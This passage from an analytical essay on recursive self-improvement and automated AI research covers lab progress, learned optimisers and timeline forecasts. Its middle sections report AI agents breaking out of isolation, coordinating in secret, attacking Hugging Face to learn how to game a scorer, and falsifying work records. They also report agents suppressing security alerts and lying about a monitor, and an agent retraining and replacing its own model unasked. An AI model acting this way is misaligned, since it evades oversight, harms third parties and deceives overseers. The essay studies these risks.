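That fits with what Anthropic later found in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report on abilities and risks released with the model in September 2026. The company saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This is evidence against an intelligence explosion already under way at Anthropic, but AI could still have had a large effect, since making progress 1.5 times as fast would fall short of a doubling.

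*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic tested for a change in the trend of its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. When Anthropic split the trend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth nearly doubled, from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. When it split the trend at the next model, Opus 4.6, growth more than quadrupled, from 15.7 to 67.4. The two results differ so much because Mythos Preview, released only two months after Opus 4.6, was an unusually big step. One big step can make a short trend very steep, so only the scores of later models can show whether the faster pace lasted.

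A lasting change can also have causes other than AI doing more of the work. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on the index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. At that time AI still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning.

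Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, believe the gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close. They base this on the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, not on a separate measurement.

The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had a high level of access to the company, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster, so readers can't check the reasoning. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

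### Where the laboratories are on the 2002 scale

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be at the third of the six stages in Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, where AI may do a significant share of the work but almost all progress comes from people's creativity. They are past the second stage because AI's contribution is no longer small compared with the staff's. But OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and an Anthropic employee said that people have the ideas and the models implement and test them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a review for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no AI system that a company has disclosed using sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

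Some of the work already looks like the fourth stage, in which people and AI make the same kind of contribution but people are better at it. Anthropic studied 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

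The researcher had chosen badly at these moments. At 127 others, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, an AI that won 64 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second would win 42 per cent overall. It would be useful as a second opinion but would choose less well than the researcher. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers also designed all their own experiments, though their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

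The third stage may understate what AI contributes, because Anthropic says that Claude is now good at the small fixes behind most progress in AI. If Claude comes up with many of these fixes itself, it is no longer true that almost all progress comes from people, but nobody has published a count of Claude's fixes. The third stage is still better supported, because small fixes help only when somebody has chosen a good direction, and Anthropic says that Claude remains far behind people at choosing goals.

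The Automation Index would not necessarily show when a laboratory moved to a later stage. If Claude led every task but people came up with every idea behind the prompts, the laboratory would remain at the third stage. The prompts could also become so general, such as "make the next model better at mathematics", that Claude supplied nearly all the ideas. The laboratory would be at the sixth stage, where AI does more of the development than people. The index would still rate the work AL4, because a person wrote the prompt and supervised.

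Staff might not notice this change by reading the agents' work, because there is far too much of it. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. A laboratory could track the change by recording which improvements began as an AI's idea, but Sarma and colleagues found that there is no systematic reporting of this.

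## Abilities and behaviour that appeared without being designed

An unintended seed AI would have abilities that its developers never aimed for, and it could arise unnoticed only if a laboratory overlooked what its own systems were doing. Unintended abilities and lapses of this kind have both occurred on a smaller scale. Language models began to program as a by-product of learning to predict text, and in July 2026 agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers after staff had missed weeks of warning signs. Nobody has reported a system that went on to improve itself without people.

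### By-products of predicting text

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, only to predict the next piece of text. In "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", Tom Brown and colleagues tested whether it could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. When shown some solved two-digit additions and then a new one, GPT-3 gave the right answer every time, while a version with 13 billion weights was right only about half the time. Nobody had written a routine for addition or a method for learning from examples, and the weights stayed fixed during the tests. Researchers call this ability to learn from the prompt in-context learning. OpenAI's previous model had shown traces of it, so it was not a complete surprise.

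GPT-3 could also write simple programs from a description in English, but very badly. When Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI gave it 164 short programming problems in 2021, it solved none. GPT-J, a much smaller open model whose training text included more code, solved 11 per cent at the first attempt. Codex, which OpenAI had trained further on public code, solved 29 per cent.

Only the beginning of the ability was a by-product, and a company that saw its value developed the rest on purpose. Skill at AI research could also begin as a by-product and then grow as developers tried to build a better programmer. But programming skill doesn't automatically bring research skill, since the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested were capable engineers but could not answer the research questions.

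An ability is easier to overlook if it appears suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed many tasks on which small models scored close to chance and large ones did well, with little in between. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. For example, if a model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its chance of getting each step right from 80 per cent to 90 and then 95 raises its chance of finishing the task from 11 per cent to 35 and then 60. Counting only finished tasks can make steady progress on the steps look like a leap. A laboratory that scores only complete research projects may therefore get little warning before its models can do them.

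### Learned optimisers

In-context learning is a learning process produced by another learning process. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the general possibility in "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2019). They defined an optimiser as a system that searches through possible answers or plans for one that scores well on a goal it represents internally. Training is a search for good weights. If the resulting network is also an optimiser, it is a learned one, which they called a mesa-optimiser.

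Suppose a company trains a network to choose delivery routes. The network might store rules, such as taking the ring road from the depot to the station, or it might compare several routes for every delivery and pick the shortest, which would make it a learned optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues expected training to favour learned optimisers when situations vary too much for stored rules to cover. Their main worry was that a learned optimiser might search for the wrong thing. If the shortest route in the training examples always had the fewest turns, the network might have learned to minimise turns instead of distance.

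Lauro Langosco and colleagues later produced an error of this kind in a video game. They trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. They did not show that the agent worked by searching, so it may have learned only a habit of running to the end.

Other networks provide better evidence of hidden learning and planning. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks to find the rule that links pairs of numbers. A prompt might pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, then ask for the partner of 4. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, could solve this by starting with a multiplier of 0 and repeatedly correcting it to make its predictions fit the examples better. With one choice of step size, the multiplier becomes 1.5, 2.25 and then about 2.63, so the predicted partner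 of 4 goes from 6 to 9 to 10.5, approaching the correct answer of 12. The networks did something very similar as the numbers passed through their layers. Other researchers dispute whether large language models learn from prompts in the same way.

Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the search program that normally accompanies it. In positions with a single best line of play, they predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. The network evidently looks ahead, although nobody programmed it to.

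These networks show that training can produce a search or learning process that nobody wrote. But none of them can improve itself. A network loses whatever it learns from a prompt when the prompt ends, and it has no way to change the training that produced it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Its models had never solved 198 of them, and some were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files.

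The agents did not need the attack to get the answers. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task within four hours. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. METR found that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

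The evidence for this motive comes from the agents' messages and their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This reasoning is useful evidence, but it may leave out part of what determined the action. The three investigators also relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable, because most of the about 1,300 records of agents' work were far too long for people to read in full.

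The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board during its active periods, and others passed on parts of their assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest. Many noted that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, while a few refused.

OpenAI found likely causes in its models' training for behaviour it had not trained them to show. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Some of this cheating earned rewards, and reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common. OpenAI believes the agents' secret communication grew out of training in which it had allowed agents to work together. The agents also rarely gave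 up, and 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those they discussed on the message board.

The reinforcement of cheating comes closer to unplanned self-modification than the attack does. Agents found ways to cheat, and OpenAI's training then adjusted the weights in ways that made similar behaviour more likely. The agents did not have to intend this, and there is no reason to think it made the model better at research. But the same mechanism could strengthen any behaviour that earned a reward, including behaviour the developers would have stopped if they had seen it.

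METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether the behaviour emerged suddenly and whether they can trace it to particular training runs. The findings would show how much warning a developer could get by examining a model during training.

### Weeks of missed signs

An agent left a note for other agents during training on 12 May. By late May, one team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the managers in charge of the response didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Their repairs wiped the board, but agents soon set up a new one after the tests restarted. OpenAI's security alerts led to the discovery only on 19 July, about a week after the main attack on Hugging Face, when agents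 had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others because the information did not reach the people who could have interpreted it. OpenAI was monitoring chains of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

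This is evidence that a laboratory can fail to notice something important in its own systems. The start of open-ended self-improvement might be even harder to notice, because it need not cause outages or break any rules. If agents were improving the next model as instructed, they would appear to be doing their jobs well.

In a separate incident from the one in July, a model created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that in October two OpenAI agents weakened the system that watches for misbehaviour. One had an instruction not to send messages on Slack, took this to cover safety notifications, and suppressed automatic security alerts. The other left out a safety monitor when it copied some code, then wrongly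 claimed to have included it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for excuses to do so.

### Did any system train its own successor?

OpenAI did not report that any agent in the July incident changed its own weights or trained a successor. The agents used other people's computing power, but they did not buy any or replicate, as ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out. They were trying to get a better score, and the investigators described no plan to build a better model.

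Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a controlled experiment in which a coding agent was given a routine software-maintenance task. The agent further trained the model it was running on and replaced it with the new version, without being told to do either. The new version then also ran the agent's future instances. The researchers had given the agent access to the weights, training tools and a way to install the result, and they were studying which conditions make this behaviour more likely.

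This is self-modification, but it isn't evidence of recursive self-improvement. Irregular emphasises that training by the agent could remove a model's learned refusals or store information in its weights that someone could later recover.

### Tests of self-replication

A model that could copy itself to other computers might be able to continue a self-improvement loop after its developers tried to stop it. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication. It divides the ability into four parts: getting money and computing power, getting the model's weights, running a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running.

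Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task, and in nine groups on the hardest versions. The models could rent computers and write programs that spread, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that success rates on such tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

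That caveat matters because the tests are simplified and measure the skills separately. A model that succeeds in 7 per cent of attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten, but a failed attempt in the real world might alert somebody. The four parts also have to work in sequence. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one, it has only about a 6 per cent chance of completing them all.

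Replication is also a different skill from self-improvement. Copying a model leaves its weights unchanged, and improving them takes research.

### What an unplanned loop would need

For a loop to form without anyone planning it, an AI system would need several things at once, including a way to deploy the new model. The table compares the agents in the July incident with agents that help develop models inside a laboratory.

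| Requirement | What it is for | Agents in the July incident | Research agents in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | A model to start from | None reported | Often, because their tasks involve models |
| Training code | Turning an idea into new weights | None reported | Yes, for tasks that involve training |
| Large computing power | Experiments and training | Their own test machines, and other machines they broke into | As much as the laboratory assigns to them |
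| A measure of success | Deciding which changes to keep | A test score, whose rules they misunderstood | Speed, error rates and test scores |
| A way to install the result | Letting the new model do the next round | None reported | Usually through a person's approval |

People deliberately give research agents most of these things. Sarma and colleagues describe such agents as having insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Chan and colleagues note that AI research also suits automation better than most work because it happens mainly on computers and has many clear measures of success.

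Large laboratories also have enough computing power to run an enormous number of agents. Chan and colleagues estimate how many as follows:

1. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.
2. A model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that lasts up to eight hours.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives the output of about 20 million researchers. The second figure could be about ten times too high or too low, so they give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

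This assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that it could use all the chips that serve customers. Millions of agents would need other chips for their experiments. An unplanned loop that took over a large part of a laboratory's computing power would probably attract attention, because researchers already compete for it. A loop that stayed within its assigned budget could go unnoticed for longer.

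Separate teams might create a self-improvement loop by accident. Suppose one team has agents write practice problems for a small model that helps with programming. A second team retrains the model on new problems every night. A third sets up a program that switches all the company's agents to the version that scores best. Each team has only automated a tedious job, but together they have arranged for the newest model to write the problems that train its successor. The loop would probably stall, as most of the published experiments did. If it didn't, the company would have a self-improving system that nobody had decided to start.

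Many organisations outside the leading laboratories can download a model and give an agent the tools to retrain it. They far outnumber the laboratories and may supervise their systems less. Irregular's experiment suggests that an accidental change to a model's weights could happen at one of them. Sustained improvement is much less likely there, because few could afford the experiments.

A laboratory that is already automating its research therefore seems the most likely place for an unplanned self-improvement loop that keeps going. The main counterargument is that laboratories know the danger and watch for it. The July incident weakens that argument, because the agents acted in a part of the company that its best monitoring did not cover. But the leading companies are trying to automate AI research, so their most likely accident is building a seed AI without noticing, rather than building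 one without intending to.

### How a laboratory might notice

Anthropic and OpenAI have each defined levels of AI research ability at which they would need stronger safeguards. The table gives the levels from the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Threshold | What would meet it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Ability |
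| Anthropic, upper | AI can dramatically accelerate AI progress | Effect on the pace of progress |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Effect on researchers |
| OpenAI, "Critical", first test | An AI agent is a superhuman research scientist | Ability |
| OpenAI, "Critical", second test | AI produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Past pace of progress |

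OpenAI's framework calls the second "Critical" test a lagging indicator. If progress ran at five times the 2024 pace for three months, the laboratory would have made 15 months' worth of progress by the time it met the test. In its later assessments, Anthropic looks for a doubling in the pace of progress, and in the latest it found no sustained one. That signal would also come late. Suppose progress suddenly doubled and the laboratory released a model every three months. If it needed three models to tell a lasting change from one unusually good model, it would learn of the doubling after nine months, having already made 18 months' worth of progress. It would learn even later if most of the first model's development took place before the change. It would then still have to work out whether AI or additional chips had caused the acceleration.

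Speed can also be the wrong thing to measure. A seed AI with low returns to research might never double the pace of progress, and a laboratory could double its pace while still depending on its researchers for every important idea.

Tests of ability can give an earlier warning, because a laboratory can run them before it puts a model to work. But they depend on the model showing what it can do, and the July agents spent days trying to manipulate a test. The agents also tampered with records of their own work. More than 7 per cent of the records investigators examined contained false outputs. Greenblatt describes the ones they saw as easy to spot, though, and found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

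Monitoring agents as they work is faster still. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Dangerous or forbidden behaviour triggers these alerts, so an agent that retrained a model without permission would set one off. A crossing that resulted from approved work might not.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report what share of research contributions comes from AI and how fast efficiency is improving. They want governments and outside auditors to see these figures because a company could automate much of its research before outsiders knew. They admit that nobody has yet precisely defined the start of an intelligence explosion.

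The start of open-ended self-improvement is easier to define, and a laboratory could test for it on a small scale. It could give the same model and computing power to two groups for three months, one made up of researchers and agents and the other of agents alone. If the agents alone kept finding improvements at nearly the same rate, that would be a warning even if the laboratory's overall pace had not changed. Three months might still be too short to show whether the improvements would eventually run out.

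## Forecasts and surveys of when it will happen

People have been predicting self-improving AI for about seventy years, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to judge their accuracy. Current forecasts range from 2027 to well into the next century. Much of that spread exists because people are predicting different things, and several of the earliest dates rest on a single trend in the length of tasks that AI can do.

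### Early forecasts

In January 2001 a member of a mailing list asked Yudkowsky why the Singularity, meaning the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, kept getting closer. He remembered Yudkowsky's date moving from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 was now so far past the expected date that the man could rely on it. He gave several reasons for the change:

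- He believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, which is a cluster of ordinary computers.
- He had cut his estimate of the computing power required by three or four orders of magnitude, because he thought the brain used most of its parallel power to make up for slow neurons.
- Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and so, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science and commercial AI.
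- He had stopped asking how absurd it was to expect a state pension, and started asking when he would have to do things if he wanted to do them before the Singularity.

The last reason replaces the most likely date with the earliest date worth planning for, so it isn't evidence about AI. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess in those years was about 2008–2015, and that he had widened it to 2005–2020. He also had a target date of 2005, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting with $100 million a year in funding.

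Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, counts Yudkowsky's forecast of 2005 to 2020 as clearly wrong. I agree, since even GPT-3, the best language model of 2020, could barely program. Garfinkel admits that he deliberately chose poor predictions, so his list is not a fair sample of Yudkowsky's record.

Garfinkel also criticises a 2008 forecast in which Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a new insight building, in a basement, an AI that could reprogram itself. Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky, expected computing power and accumulated knowledge to matter more. Garfinkel thinks events have favoured Hanson, because recent progress has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data. A small team could still build such an AI, but the systems closest to automating AI research belong to companies with hundreds of thousands of chips.

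Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, gave a more careful forecast in about 2012. He put the chance of roughly human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2017, 50 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2062, and thought it most likely to arrive between 2020 and 2030. He expected computers that could simulate a brain to become widely available around then. He thought an AI would probably need less computing power than that, but that its software might arrive five to ten years after suitable hardware.

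The hardware part has held up. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in late 2022, is as fast as a brain by Carlsmith's middle estimate. Adding a lag of five to ten years gives 2027 to 2032. Demski warned that he had both doubled and halved his numbers in the previous few minutes. Halving and doubling his median of 15 years gives a range of 2019 to 2042.

He was much more sceptical about what would follow. He thought a human-level AI had almost no chance of becoming massively superhuman within five years by modifying itself, but a 90 per cent chance if it also obtained more computing power. Models of self-improvement still depend on whether better software can make up for scarce chips.

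In 2014 a software developer claimed on an online forum that every part of a seed AI already existed and only needed assembling. He thought a well-funded project would take about five years, and that his own simplified design would take two. Without such a project, he expected general AI in one or two decades. He based this on OpenCog, an open-source system for combining many AI methods. He considered his design too dangerous to publish, so others could not check it.

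Nobody funded the project, so the five-year claim was never tested. It still looks badly wrong, because researchers did not publish the transformer until 2017, and the parts he wanted to combine were not the ones that later worked. One of his critics also seems to have been wrong. The critic thought it would take at least 20 years for a machine to write code as well as a human programmer, but twelve years later Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code.

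### The record as a whole

These examples fit a larger pattern. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They found the following, leaving out dates beyond 2100 when they measured the spread:

- The dates had a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else, so experts agreed with one another no better than other people did.
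- More than a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the forecaster was writing.
- Predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates were still to come.
- Forecasters did not tend to choose dates just early enough to save their own lives, as some people had suspected.

Experts are usually good at tasks that give them quick feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts that AI will arrive in 20 years finds out too late to improve their forecasts.

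Forecasters with impressive credentials can still be wrong. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College working on machines that could use language, form concepts and "improve themselves". They hoped for a significant advance on at least one of these problems. They knew as much about computers as anybody alive, and their plan divided the work sensibly. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, attacked the field's optimism in 1965 and turned out to be far more accurate, though Armstrong and colleagues think a reasonable person at the time should have trusted the Dartmouth group more.

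Not all experts have been optimists, though. AI Impacts describes a 1972 poll in which 67 computer scientists split roughly evenly between expecting human-level AI in 20 years, in 50 years, and later than that. The first group was wrong, and so was the second by any demanding definition, but the third may still be right. Open Philanthropy (2016) checked the original texts of many old predictions and found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. Failed predictions from that period are therefore weak evidence that today's forecasters are too optimistic.

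In the 2020s, many forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. They changed their forecast to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one in July of that year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares collected these examples in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (2025).

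Metaculus forecasts have since become steadier. In July 2026, users expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032, close to the 2033 they gave three years earlier, if the two questions are comparable. A predicted date that barely changes over three years is a better sign than one that always remains 20 years away, but it doesn't show that the date is right.

### What the current forecasts predict

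The forecast closest to a seed AI comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to a May 2026 article in The Decoder, he gives about a 30 per cent chance that an AI will build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year and the chance rises evenly through 2028, it reaches 50 per cent around the end of August 2028. Building a successor would not prove that AI can keep improving itself, because the successor might be no better at research than the system that built it.

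OpenAI, which says it has already built an AI research intern, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This date is a target, as 2005 was for Yudkowsky, and companies set targets partly to motivate staff and investors. OpenAI is better informed than Yudkowsky was and has far more money, but it has not published a probability of meeting the date.

In a September 2026 paper on automating AI research, Chan and 21 coauthors cite tentative extrapolations that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. They expect AI to automate most AI research work within a few years, and think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. They also note that current models have weaknesses. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

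Their paper contains a further forecast of what would happen after full automation:

1. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months.
2. From one set of estimates of the returns to research, each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before.
3. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months and make progress more than ten times as fast, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

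If full automation came in mid-2028, which they do not predict, the tenfold pace would arrive near the end of 2029 by this calculation. It uses central estimates of r that range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI. In two of those fields, the range of uncertainty extends below 1, where progress would slow down instead. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when laboratories were adding chips quickly.

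In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI begins 2027 doing research tasks under human direction and ends the year improving itself faster than people can follow. *AI 2027* presented 2027 as the most likely single year, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had a median of about 2028. The starting point looks realistic because agents at OpenAI and Anthropic already work in roughly this way, but the rest of the scenario is still untested.

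Forecasts of human-level AI are mostly later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May. The institute asked panellists about an AI that would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree such an AI existed before 2100. Assuming that it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combining the experts' two figures gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The institute has warned that, judging by recent test results, its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

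The largest survey of AI researchers, conducted by AI Impacts in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Katja Grace and colleagues published it as "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI". The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. On a separate question, about when machines could take over every occupation, the combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. The two dates should have been close together, because occupations consist of tasks.

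| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | An AI builds its successor without people | About 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | It has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Chan and colleagues | AI can do research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 (a tentative extrapolation) |
| Metaculus users | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
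| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |

An average of these dates would be meaningless because they are for different events. An AI could automate AI research and still be unable to do a lawyer's job, so someone could consistently give an early date for one and a late date for the other. The table also mixes a company's target with medians, and one of those medians assumes that the event happens this century.

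The forecasts are not independent either. Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both helped write the September paper. Their knowledge of unreleased systems is valuable, but their companies benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Three early dates from overlapping groups shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence.

The disagreement is only partly about definitions. Anyone who accepted both 2028 for a successor built without people and 2050 for the Forecasting Research Institute's event would have to believe that AI could do all the work of improving AI for 22 years before it beat most professionals at their jobs. That could happen if self-improvement quickly ran out of computing power or ideas, but more probably Clark and the median expert disagree about how fast AI is improving.

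### Extending the trend in task length

Many forecasts of an early date are based on METR's time horizons. METR measures how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. An agent may need only a few minutes to do a task that takes a person two hours.

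METR put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. That figure leads to a date as follows:

1. A working month is about 160 hours, ten times as long as 16 hours.
2. Growing tenfold takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings.
3. If the horizon doubles every four months, this takes about 13 months.
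4. Thirteen months after March 2026 is April 2027.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January 2026, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Several later estimates are close to four months, including the 4 to 4.5 months in the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month | Horizon in mid-2028 |
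|---|---|---|
| 3 months | January 2027 | More than 4 working years |
| 4 months | April 2027 | About 11 working months |
| 7 months | February 2028 | About 1.5 working months |

Chan and colleagues used a doubling time of about three months and concluded only that by mid-2028 AI would manage tasks that take several months, a more cautious forecast than the one in the top row.

METR's tests can no longer show whether the trend is continuing. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks aren't suited to them. If the trend doubles every four months, the best models should have reached about 54 hours by October 2026, but nobody can confirm this until METR has longer tasks. These take a lot of work to create, because skilled people must spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes.

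A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for a system that has to work alone. An AI with that chance at each of five month-long tasks would finish all five about 3 per cent of the time, unless it noticed its failures and could try again. If the tasks a model completes 80 per cent of the time are a fifth as long as those it completes half the time, AI would reach an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take a working month in early 2028, about nine months later than it would reach 50 per cent.

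Agents with a longer horizon may still be unable to choose good research questions. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, unlike the open questions that agents failed on in Kirgis and colleagues' tests.

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that need only grind, meaning hard work and resources that people can be confident will get them there, from goals that need insight, a new idea that might come next week or in 50 years. People can forecast grind fairly well by extending a trend. If automating AI research takes only more training on longer tasks, METR's trend is a good guide, but the trend could stop at any point if an insight is missing. A shortage of resources could also slow it. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, although training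 on problems with checkable answers may make up for some of the shortfall.

Still, extrapolating the trend has been more accurate than many experts' intuition. In late summer 2025 a researcher at a leading AI company told interviewers that he was planning on the horizon doubling every four months and that a 40-hour horizon might be five doublings away. Those figures imply a horizon of about four hours in March 2026 and 40 hours in spring 2027. The actual horizon in March 2026 was at least four times as long.

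### Interviews with 25 researchers

That researcher took part in a study by Field, Douglas and Krueger, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The 40- to 60-minute interviews covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks were.

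Seventeen participants described much the same sequence, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research projects. They disagreed about how hard the later steps would be. Most of those at leading companies saw a fairly clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part would be telling which ideas are good, since an AI can easily produce thousands.

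Only two participants clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the interviews. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

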